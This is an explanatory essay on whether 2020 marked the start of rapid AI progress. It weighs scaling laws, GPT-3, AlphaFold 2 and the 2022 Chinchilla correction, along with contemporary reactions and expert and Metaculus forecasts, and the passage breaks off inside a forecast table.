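# Was 2020 the turning point for AI? Dating the start of rapid AI progress

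## What does it mean to call 2020 a turning point for AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in recent years, but observers disagree about when the rapid progress began. One common answer is 2020. In May of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text and can then write, translate and answer questions. Two months later, Michael Bukatin wrote in *Transformer Revolution* (2020) that "a new epoch has started". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also chose 2020 as a dividing line in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power. He also said that these dates were approximate.

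Other people prefer other dates. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted by a reader on Latent Space, said the start of the deep learning revolution is usually dated to 2012, when a graduate student trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) dates a new phase of rapid development from the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, felt like "an inflection point" for writing software.

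Some of these people contradict one another. Others only seem to, because they mean different things by a turning point.

Most of the evidence concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time of their release. Testers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Training compute is an input to a model rather than a measure of its ability. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

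### Four meanings

A jump is a one-time rise above the earlier trend, after which growth may continue at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events in the history of technology that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. To test 2020 for a jump, one would extend the trend of models released before May 2020 and measure how far above it GPT-3 landed. A gap of several years would confirm a jump, and a result close to the trend would refute it. Comparing GPT-3 with earlier models one by one is not enough. The New Statesman called GPT-3 "a step change in capability over its predecessors", which may be true even if those predecessors were already improving in large steps.

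Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is among the best-known arguments for the importance of GPT-3, and it contains evidence about whether AI progress jumped that year. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, the model of the year before, yet its error fell roughly as existing scaling laws predicted. (A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute.) This match does not rule out a jump, because scaling laws don't predict when a model of a given size will be built. A developer who suddenly pays for a much larger model can reach the predicted error years earlier than expected. According to the essay, training GPT-3 also took only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. This counts more strongly against a jump, at least if the claim is about compute across all of AI.

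A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of growth. The case for one in 2024 is that, in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rises by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The same claim about 2020 would need a growth rate from before 2020 and a faster one from after it. The claim would fail if one steady rate fitted both periods equally well.

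A turning point in ability is hard to date because the available measures include little data from before 2020. Epoch AI's index goes back only to December 2021, and its values before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's series starts earlier but includes few early models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the 15 models in METR's series that were the best of their time, and only two of them, GPT-2 (February 2019) and a GPT-3 model (May 2020), date from before 2022. One model is not enough to estimate a rate of growth before GPT-3. Training compute has a longer record, which can be used to test at least one prediction. In July 2020, Andy Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* argued that GPT-3 would, within months, trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

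A threshold date is when steady progress carries a system past a level that matters, such as being useful at work. The rate of progress does not have to change. Willison's "inflection point" is a threshold date, because he describes models that get "incrementally better" until they cross an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems become solvable.

Chess shows how sudden such a crossing can look to someone who judges by results, even when the underlying improvement is steady. jzhao.xyz's *Step changes from steady progress* puts the improvement of chess programs at about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo rating scale. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. A program improving at that pace is 1,000 points behind a given grandmaster 20 years before it draws level, and its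 expected score is 0.3%. Ten years later its expected score is still only 5%, but after another 20 years it is 95%.

Anyone who defends 2020 as a threshold date has to name the threshold, preferably before looking at the results. According to Branwen's essay, GPT-2 had learned common language tasks such as summarising, whereas GPT-3 could follow directions and pick up a new task from a few examples. That ability could be the threshold. The claim would fail if GPT-2 could already do this to a useful degree, or if GPT-3 did it too unreliably to matter. Even if the claim holds, it covers only that ability. Serious programming could have a different threshold date, such as late 2025.

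A recognition date is when people changed their beliefs about AI, whether or not its rate of progress had changed. The evidence consists of dated statements, forecasts and budgets. Sutskever's account is partly about recognition, since he says that with GPT-3 and the scaling laws "suddenly everyone realized we should scale". Quanta Magazine's (2025) history, told by language researchers, has a separate chapter on 2020 to 2022 and includes the phrase "a field in crisis". The economist Tyler Cowen also noticed early. His 2020 column, partly reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now* (2025), called GPT-3 a contender for the most newsworthy event of that year. But Branwen complained at the time of "remarkably little interest from researchers", and the blog Global Nerdy argues that the world at large overlooked GPT-3 until ChatGPT gave it a friendly interface. The recognition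 date therefore depends on whose beliefs are meant, and may be 2020 for some people in AI laboratories and 2022 for almost everyone else.

Recognition is poor evidence for the other meanings, because people can notice a steady trend years after it began. But recognition can cause a trend break. If Jones was right, companies that saw what GPT-3 could do would spend much more on the next model, and this change in belief would speed up growth.

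### The knee that moves

Any chart of exponential growth seems to have a "knee" where a flat line turns upwards. People often use the knee to date a turning point, but that date is meaningless.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Suppose a quantity stands at 1 in January 2015 and doubles every seven months, the doubling time METR first estimated for time horizons. After t months its value is 2^(t/7), so it grows about 3.3-fold each year. Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal amounts, while on a log scale they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The table gives the height of the quantity's line on three charts, as a share of each chart's full height.

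| January of | Value | Ordinary axis, chart ends in 2020 | Ordinary axis, chart ends in 2026 | Log scale, chart ends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| 2018 | 35 | 9% | 0.007% | 27% |
| 2019 | 116 | 30% | 0.02% | 36% |
| 2020 | 380 | 100% | 0.08% | 45% |
| 2023 | 13,400 | – | 3% | 73% |
| 2024 | 44,100 | – | 9% | 82% |
| 2025 | 144,700 | – | 30% | 91% |
| 2026 | 474,900 | – | 100% | 100% |

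On the chart that ends in 2020, the line stays near zero until about 2018 and then rises steeply, so a reader would place the bend in 2018. When a chart of the same quantity extends to 2026, the bend appears in 2024 and the earlier rise looks flat. On a version of this chart 20 centimetres tall, the value for 2020 would be less than a fifth of a millimetre above zero.

A line that doubles in height every seven months is at a fraction 2^(−s/7) of its final height s months before the end of the chart, whatever the end date. If readers see the knee where the line reaches a tenth of its final height, the knee always falls about 23 months before the end, so it moves forward one month for every month of new data. On a chart drawn in December 2021, it would fall in January 2020.

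On a log scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, so no date stands out. MathBench's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, demonstrates this with a population of bacteria. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "straightened" by taking the log?* explains that the line curves upwards where the growth factor is rising and flattens where it is falling. A trend break in exponential growth therefore looks like a corner between two straight lines, and a jump looks like a step between two parallel ones.

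This works when the log scale is on the vertical axis. Charts of AI ability often plot model size on a horizontal log scale, whether or not the vertical axis is also logarithmic. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) warns that a horizontal log scale can make a line appear to take off at a threshold that does not exist. Suppose that accuracy is 25 + 0.3X, where X is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in some unit. On ordinary axes, this is a straight line. On a horizontal log scale, the step from X = 1 to X = 10 adds less than 3 points of accuracy, while the equally long step from X = 10 to X = 100 adds 27.

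### Exponentials, S-curves and inflection points

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes from bending one way to bending the other. At that point the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, switches sign. An exponential curve f(t) = A·e^(kt), with A and k positive, has the second derivative k²·A·e^(kt). This is positive at every t, so the curve has no inflection point in 2020 or any other year.

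An S-curve has an inflection point, where growth is fastest and starts to slow. The standard version is f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is a ceiling that the curve approaches and m is the date of the inflection point, when the curve reaches half of L. Annual gains increase until m and shrink afterward, so calling 2020 the inflection point of such a curve would strictly mean that annual gains had been shrinking ever since. An inflection point can also mark a change from slowing to accelerating growth, but then progress must have been slowing before 2020, which advocates of that date do not usually argue.

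Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell apart from the exponential it starts out following. When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it lies only 10% below the exponential, a difference that ordinary noise can hide. At the inflection point, it lies 50% below.

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), though they caution that the two fits had different aims. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, while they fitted the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons most of the weight. Later results also count against their date. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports METR's estimates as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The ceiling of this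 kind of S-curve is exactly twice its height at the inflection point, so to reach 719 minutes, the curve would have had to be at 360 minutes or more in June 2025. That is well above the estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out five months later. The estimates for such long tasks have wide margins of error, but the mismatch is large.

Their second model is more useful for thinking about 2020. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the newer practice of training models to work through a problem at length before answering. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves keeps growing steeply, at a gradually falling rate, until the last of them levels off. A fairly smooth overall trend can therefore include several technologies that each sped up and then slowed down. GPT-3 could mark the start of rapid growth in one of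 them without visibly changing the overall trend.

### Does ability have a unit?

All of this assumes that the vertical axis is meaningful, but Lewis argues that for AI ability it is not. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, and it remains half as large in Fahrenheit. Test scores do not necessarily support such comparisons. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better, but hardly "50% better at mathematics". Benchmarks can rank models, but Lewis thinks they cannot establish the size of the gaps between them. The ECI's scale is also arbitrary. The data site Globaia notes that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

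The objection matters because a speed-up on one measure can disappear on another. Lewis finds that on METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score goes with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If models gained 6 points every seven months, their scores would therefore rise linearly while their time horizons grew exponentially. Epoch AI has to choose a scale before it can look for a speed-up, and *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the logarithm of time horizons. GPT-3's advance also looked different depending on how it was judged. Branwen thought it a qualitative leap and found it odd that the standard language benchmarks of the day largely failed to show one.

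A sudden change in the rate of progress appears as a corner on a chart, and the corner survives any smooth conversion to another scale. The conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given moment by the same number, so if the rate suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on the other. A gradual bend, by contrast, can disappear when the scale changes. In practice, though, frontier models appear months apart and their scores are noisy, so a corner and a gradual bend can look alike. The conversion may also have a corner of its own, for instance where a test moves from easy tasks to harder ones of another type. Lewis suspects that this explains part of the apparent speed-up of 2024.

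The best reply is that some units mean something outside the test. Hours of work, dollars and arithmetic operations all have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. Lewis grants much of this and considers economic measures the least bad, since a doubling of unemployment would matter to people in a way that an ECI of 300 does not. But each of these units measures something narrower than how capable AI is. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers, by Lewis's account, found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Training compute is easier to interpret and its records go back well before 2020, so researchers can use it to test properly for a trend break in that year. That test would measure how much computation developers used, and a separate argument would have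 to connect that to what their models could do.

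## What happened in AI in 2020, and how was it received?

The case for 2020 starts with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published in January by a team based mainly at OpenAI. The team trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and measured how well they predicted the next word. The error fell along smooth curves as the models, the data and the training compute grew, while the shape of the network made little difference. GPT-3 followed in May. In November, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. People who date rapid progress to 2020 tend to treat these results as one discovery, namely that developers now had a general recipe for AI and that it would keep improving if someone paid for more computing power.

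### What a larger model gains

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. For models with ample data and training time, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

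Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Making N a hundred times larger lowers the loss by about 30%, because 100^(−0.076) is about 0.70.

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 at GPT-2's size of 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 at GPT-3's size of 175 billion. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct next token, so that probability rises from about 10% to about 20%.

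Returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters removes only 5% of the loss, and halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The corresponding law for training compute has an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, even if developers divide it optimally between model size and data. The formulas were valuable because a laboratory could use them to estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it.

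Kaplan and colleagues warned that they had no theory to explain their scaling laws. They expected the curves to flatten eventually, because no model can predict human writing perfectly. Two of their formulas also contradicted each other beyond roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, an estimate they said could be off by a factor of ten. They considered that point many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used about a third of that amount four months later. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and added that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

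### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 tested both points. It was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model in the January study, which had 1.5 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss continued to follow the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation.

Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a larger improvement, claiming that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The comparison appears to mix units, because the GPT-2 figure uses base-2 logarithms while the formula behind the GPT-3 figure seems to use natural logarithms, as OpenAI usually does. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the fall is about 25%, close to the fall expected from the January laws.

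GPT-3's new ability to learn from the prompt, the text a user gives the model, attracted the most attention. Until then, the standard way to adapt a language model to a particular task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. A GPT-3 user could instead write a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence. The model would continue the pattern by translating the last sentence, without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning. They typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once.

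They compared its few-shot scores with the best earlier results, most of which came from fine-tuned models:

| Test | Task | Previous best | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 68.0% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school reading questions | 90.0% | 46.8% |
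| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 76.1% | 49.4% |

The TriviaQA result is impressive because the previous record holder could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only what was stored in its parameters. GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC. Brown and colleagues noted that it was generally weak at tasks that compare two pieces of text, and suggested that a model that reads only from left to right may be badly suited to them.

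Without examples, GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA, 8 points above the previous best. The other 10 points of the gain came from adding examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word. In that format, even a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the old record, set by a model with 17 billion. So part of the gain came from better prompting. Some of the test passages were also in GPT-3's training data because of a bug in the filter meant to remove them, but the score barely changed when Brown and colleagues left those passages out.

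Size mattered more for arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right about half the time and failed at nearly everything harder. The full model got every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. It probably hadn't memorized the answers, since a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17. Average scores over 42 benchmarks rose smoothly with size, even though arithmetic improved abruptly. The January paper had warned of this pattern, which helps explain why GPT-3 looked sudden. Earlier models from other companies had at most 17 billion parameters, so outsiders saw all the abilities that appeared between 17 and 175 billion on a single day.

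Brown and colleagues also asked about 80 Americans to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% when a deliberately poor model wrote the articles. GPT-3's longer writing was less convincing because it repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent. The model also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

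### Access, proteins and pictures

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a private test of its API, which let outside programmers send prompts to GPT-3 over the internet. *The Scaling Hypothesis* dates the first real public notice of GPT-3 to this period, when people could try the model for themselves. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates GPT-3's unveiling to July, almost two months after OpenAI published the paper.

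AlphaFold 2 succeeded in a quite different field, biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, and for 50 years biologists had wanted a way to calculate it. Every two years, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests such methods on proteins whose shapes have not yet been made public. The 14th contest ran from May to September 2020, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November.

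CASP scores predictions from 0 to 100 on a scale called GDT, which measures how closely the predicted positions of the amino acids match the real ones. Scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind claims its AI can predict how proteins will fold*. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category, where no known structure could serve as a template. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives an average error of about 1.6 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. *AlphaFold at CASP14*, by jmersh, reports that about two-thirds of the predictions matched laboratory accuracy.

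The remaining third did not, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks focused on this a month later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) called AlphaFold 2 a real push forward but objected that it was very good in some cases and very poor in others, and that users could not tell which without already knowing the answer. He doubted that it would transform drug discovery without much more work, and thought it did nothing to advance AI as a field. His doubts about its reach looked weaker by July 2022, when DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins, but the release did not settle whether AlphaFold 2 had advanced AI as well as biology.

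Image generation and image recognition also advanced in 2020. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that diffusion models appeared unexpectedly in June 2020 and became the leading method for generating images. Vision transformers applied the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, to pictures. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites them as evidence that simple designs, made large enough, could compete with the best specialised ones.

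### One recipe for everything?

Together, these results support a broader argument, whose strong form Branwen calls the scaling hypothesis. It holds that once developers have a network design they can apply to almost any kind of data, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps the network to predict. Progress would then depend much less on new ideas and mainly on money and hardware, both of which seemed within reach. Branwen puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million and guesses that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million.

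If this is right, 2020 was a turning point because developers learned that year how to turn spending into progress, even if no measure of AI ability jumped. Ilya Sutskever similarly describes the years after 2020 as an "age of scaling".

The evidence from 2020 supports this argument most strongly for language models' loss, where a formula fitted to small models held for one more than a hundred times larger. A laboratory in 2020 could therefore calculate roughly how much loss a larger budget would remove, but it could only guess what the resulting model would be able to do. When asked whether anyone had forecast, in numbers, that learning from the prompt would appear where it did, Branwen answered "Not that I know of" and gave much the same answer about what larger models would learn next.

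AlphaFold 2 fits the argument poorly. In *9 months since GPT-3 revolution*, Bukatin, blogging as anhinga-anhinga (2021), described it as a hybrid that combined other techniques with a central component based on attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate one part of an input to another. It therefore shared an ingredient with GPT-3 but was not a larger version of the same thing. Nobody predicted its success from a scaling curve, either. John Moult, who helped to found CASP, told VentureBeat that the result showed how science keeps producing surprises. Diffusion models, a new training method, also arrived unexpectedly. Both are good evidence that 2020 was an eventful year, but they suggest that ideas still mattered, which is nearly the opposite of the scaling hypothesis.

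Even Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, expected that enlarging models trained purely to predict text would eventually run into limits. They proposed several additions, including learning goals from human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and images.

### What was new, and what dates from 2017 to 2019

Most of the ingredients were older than 2020. The transformer dates from 2017. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, which had at most a few hundred million parameters each, established the practice of training one transformer on a large body of text and then adapting it to many tasks. GPT-3 had the same design as GPT-2, except for a change to the attention pattern that saved computation.

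Learning from the prompt also predated 2020. GPT-2's developers tried it in 2019, with poor results. GPT-2 answered only 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes the ability to learn from examples in the prompt as "mostly absent" from the model. GPT-3 answered 14.6% of the questions without examples and 29.9% with them, still well short of the 44.5% achieved by a fine-tuned system with access to documents. But in 2020 the method began to work well enough to compete with fine-tuned models on some other tests.

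Companies were already building larger models too. According to Brown and colleagues, the largest transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 11 billion in 2019 and 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3 was ten times larger than that. Whether it was above the existing trend depends on the measure, and training compute is a better measure than parameters.

The idea of a scaling law has the longest history. By 2001, researchers had found power laws linking performance to the amount of data. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which Kaplan and colleagues name as among the closest work to their own. Kaplan's team added a single set of formulas for model size, data, compute and training time, tested it over a much wider range, and gave advice on how to divide a budget between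 these factors.

The new contribution of 2020 was mainly evidence. OpenAI spent several million dollars scaling up an existing design, which produced the predicted improvement and abilities that no one had predicted. This was a smaller contribution than inventing a new kind of AI, but not a trivial one. Branwen, who had closely followed earlier models, admitted having expected improvement to fall below the trend before models reached 100 billion parameters.

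### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide a compute budget turned out to be wrong. They had concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with 100 times more compute should build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes very large models such as GPT-3 to this conclusion.

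In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind repeated the exercise with more than 400 models. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data. All three gave nearly equal exponents for the two, at about 0.5, which means that a developer with a hundred times more compute should make both the model and the data about ten times larger.

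"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced the difference partly to how the earlier study had trained its models. Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps, which should become smaller towards the end of the run. The earlier study used the same schedule of step sizes for all its models, however long the run. When it measured the loss partway through, the steps were still large, so the model looked worse than it would have if the run had been planned to end there. This distorted the comparison between longer training and larger models. Many of the models in the earlier study also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

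Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

By this standard, GPT-3 had far too little training data for its size. It was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was. For the same compute as GPT-3, the rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens.

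The correction both supports and weakens the case for 2020. Loss still falls predictably with compute, and it falls faster when developers divide their compute well between model size and training data. But the 2020 recipe wasted a good deal of money, and a better one came two years later. The mistake also provides some of the clearest evidence of 2020's influence. Developers copied GPT-3 so closely that they repeated its main flaw, training several later large models, including Gopher, AI21's Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

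### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

Hardly anyone in 2020 disputed that GPT-3 was a larger version of an old design, but people disagreed about what to conclude from that.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded within days of the paper's release in a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. It described GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2", the product of an approach that several research groups had been following since 2019. Nostalgebraist admitted to not having read the paper very carefully, but the description was accurate, and Brown and colleagues said much the same of their own method. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled disappointment as the consensus at the time. Branwen disagreed with that view and was writing two years later, so the recollection is only a rough indication of the mood.

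Branwen thought GPT-3 was important precisely because it lacked new ideas. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the design obsolete, the training method crude and the data poor, and reasons that if so little refinement achieved so much, there was much more to gain. Bukatin was more emphatic, judging in July 2020 that the change was "at least as consequential as AlexNet". The following February he called GPT-3 the "AlexNet moment of the Transformer Revolution" and a bigger jump than AlexNet. He was struck that a model trained on ordinary text could often produce correct computer code from a description. He also noted that more than 20 years passed between the invention of convolutional networks, the type used in AlexNet, and AlexNet itself, but only three between the transformer and GPT-3.

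In *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs*, a column for a general audience, Tyler Cowen (2020) described GPT-3 as giving computers the facility with words that they had long had with numbers, and with images since about 2012. He thought AI seemed to have taken "a major leap forward", but noted that GPT-3 answered many questions badly. He said he was no technical expert, and much of the column is about possible uses, so it adds little evidence about the technology.

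Brooks disagreed on 1 January 2021, in an annual review of predictions he had made three years earlier. He found no surprises in 2020 and no milestones in AI. He thought the year would blend into those around it, unlike 2012, when AlexNet's results shocked and changed two research fields. He called GPT-3 overhyped and endorsed a comparison with a ouija board, in which people see what they wish to see. He saw GPT-3 as a system of words and their relationships, with no model of the world behind them.

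Brooks also claimed that the idea behind GPT-3 went back to papers on neural networks from 1956 and had only needed bigger computers. This is a stretch as history because, as he conceded, the researchers who wrote them did not know how to train such networks. But the claim puts him surprisingly close to Branwen, who also believed that GPT-3 came from computing power and not from a new principle. Brooks looked for new ideas that a non-specialist could grasp in an hour's lecture and found none, while Branwen saw plenty of evidence that old ideas would keep working at larger scale. Anyone who thinks a turning point in AI must be a new idea should side with Brooks about 2020.

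Brooks was less accurate about what would happen next. He wrote that GPT-3's unreliable output would keep it out of any serious product. ChatGPT came out less than two years later. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes it as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, itself a descendant of GPT-3. The enthusiasts made poor predictions too. Bukatin wrote in February 2021 that "true AI" might emerge at any moment, perhaps that year. Branwen expected few organisations to change course because of GPT-3, but by May 2022 was reporting that several had built their own versions.

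Opinion among specialists had begun to shift by early 2021. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report from that February, participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from more parameters and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond that model. By then the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award. But that November, nostalgebraist still thought almost everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough (nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*).

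Two later comments by advocates of 2020 weaken the case that it was the only turning point. In a March 2024 update to his original post, Bukatin called GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the next truly big revolution. In 2020, Branwen asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", a shock that sets off a race. Notes added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* identify ChatGPT as that moment.

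## When did experts and forecasters change their minds?

Blog posts and columns show what a few people thought of GPT-3. Forecasts are a better test of whether 2020 was a recognition date for larger groups, because in some surveys and on some forecasting sites, similar people answered much the same question before and after GPT-3 came out. Most of these questions are about when AI will equal or outperform humans.

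### Researchers: almost no change until 2023

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three dates with a probability for each, and AI Impacts averaged the answers into a single probability curve for each survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the years in which these curves reached 50%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey of a similar group, conducted mostly in late 2019, just before GPT-3.

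| Survey | Respondents | Date with 50% probability | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. The one-year change is too small to mean much, because Zhang and colleagues got 2058 instead of 2061 when they recalculated the 2016 result with a different averaging method.

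The last answers to the 2019 survey arrived in March 2020, before GPT-3. Its definition was easier to satisfy than the 2016 survey's, because machines only had to beat the median paid worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks, yet the date was hardly any earlier. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people from 2016, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Expectations about language were already changing, however. The 2019 respondents gave even odds that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with language transformers may explain the difference.

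The 2022 survey shows no sign that GPT-3 had changed what most researchers thought about human-level AI. The large change in their views came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched. The surveys are too far apart to show which launch mattered more, or whether opinion had begun to move before either.

On 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers' predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, and on 11 of them the dates moved later. Many experts evidently expected human-level AI in the 2040s before ChatGPT, so the 2047 date was not new either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from a poll whose first results appeared in 2014, though its respondents and question were different.

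### Metaculus: an early fall that did not last

We can date the change more precisely with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a running forecast. On one question, users predict when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can, for example, solve the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A second, harder question also requires robotic skills and passing a two-hour Turing test, in which a human questioner tries to identify the machine.

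The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the forecasts for early 2020, spring 2022 and spring 2023. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) adds two figures for the harder question, from 2020 and April 2026. The latest figures come from two Metaculus pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

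| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 early in the year, 2032 in August | 2062 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
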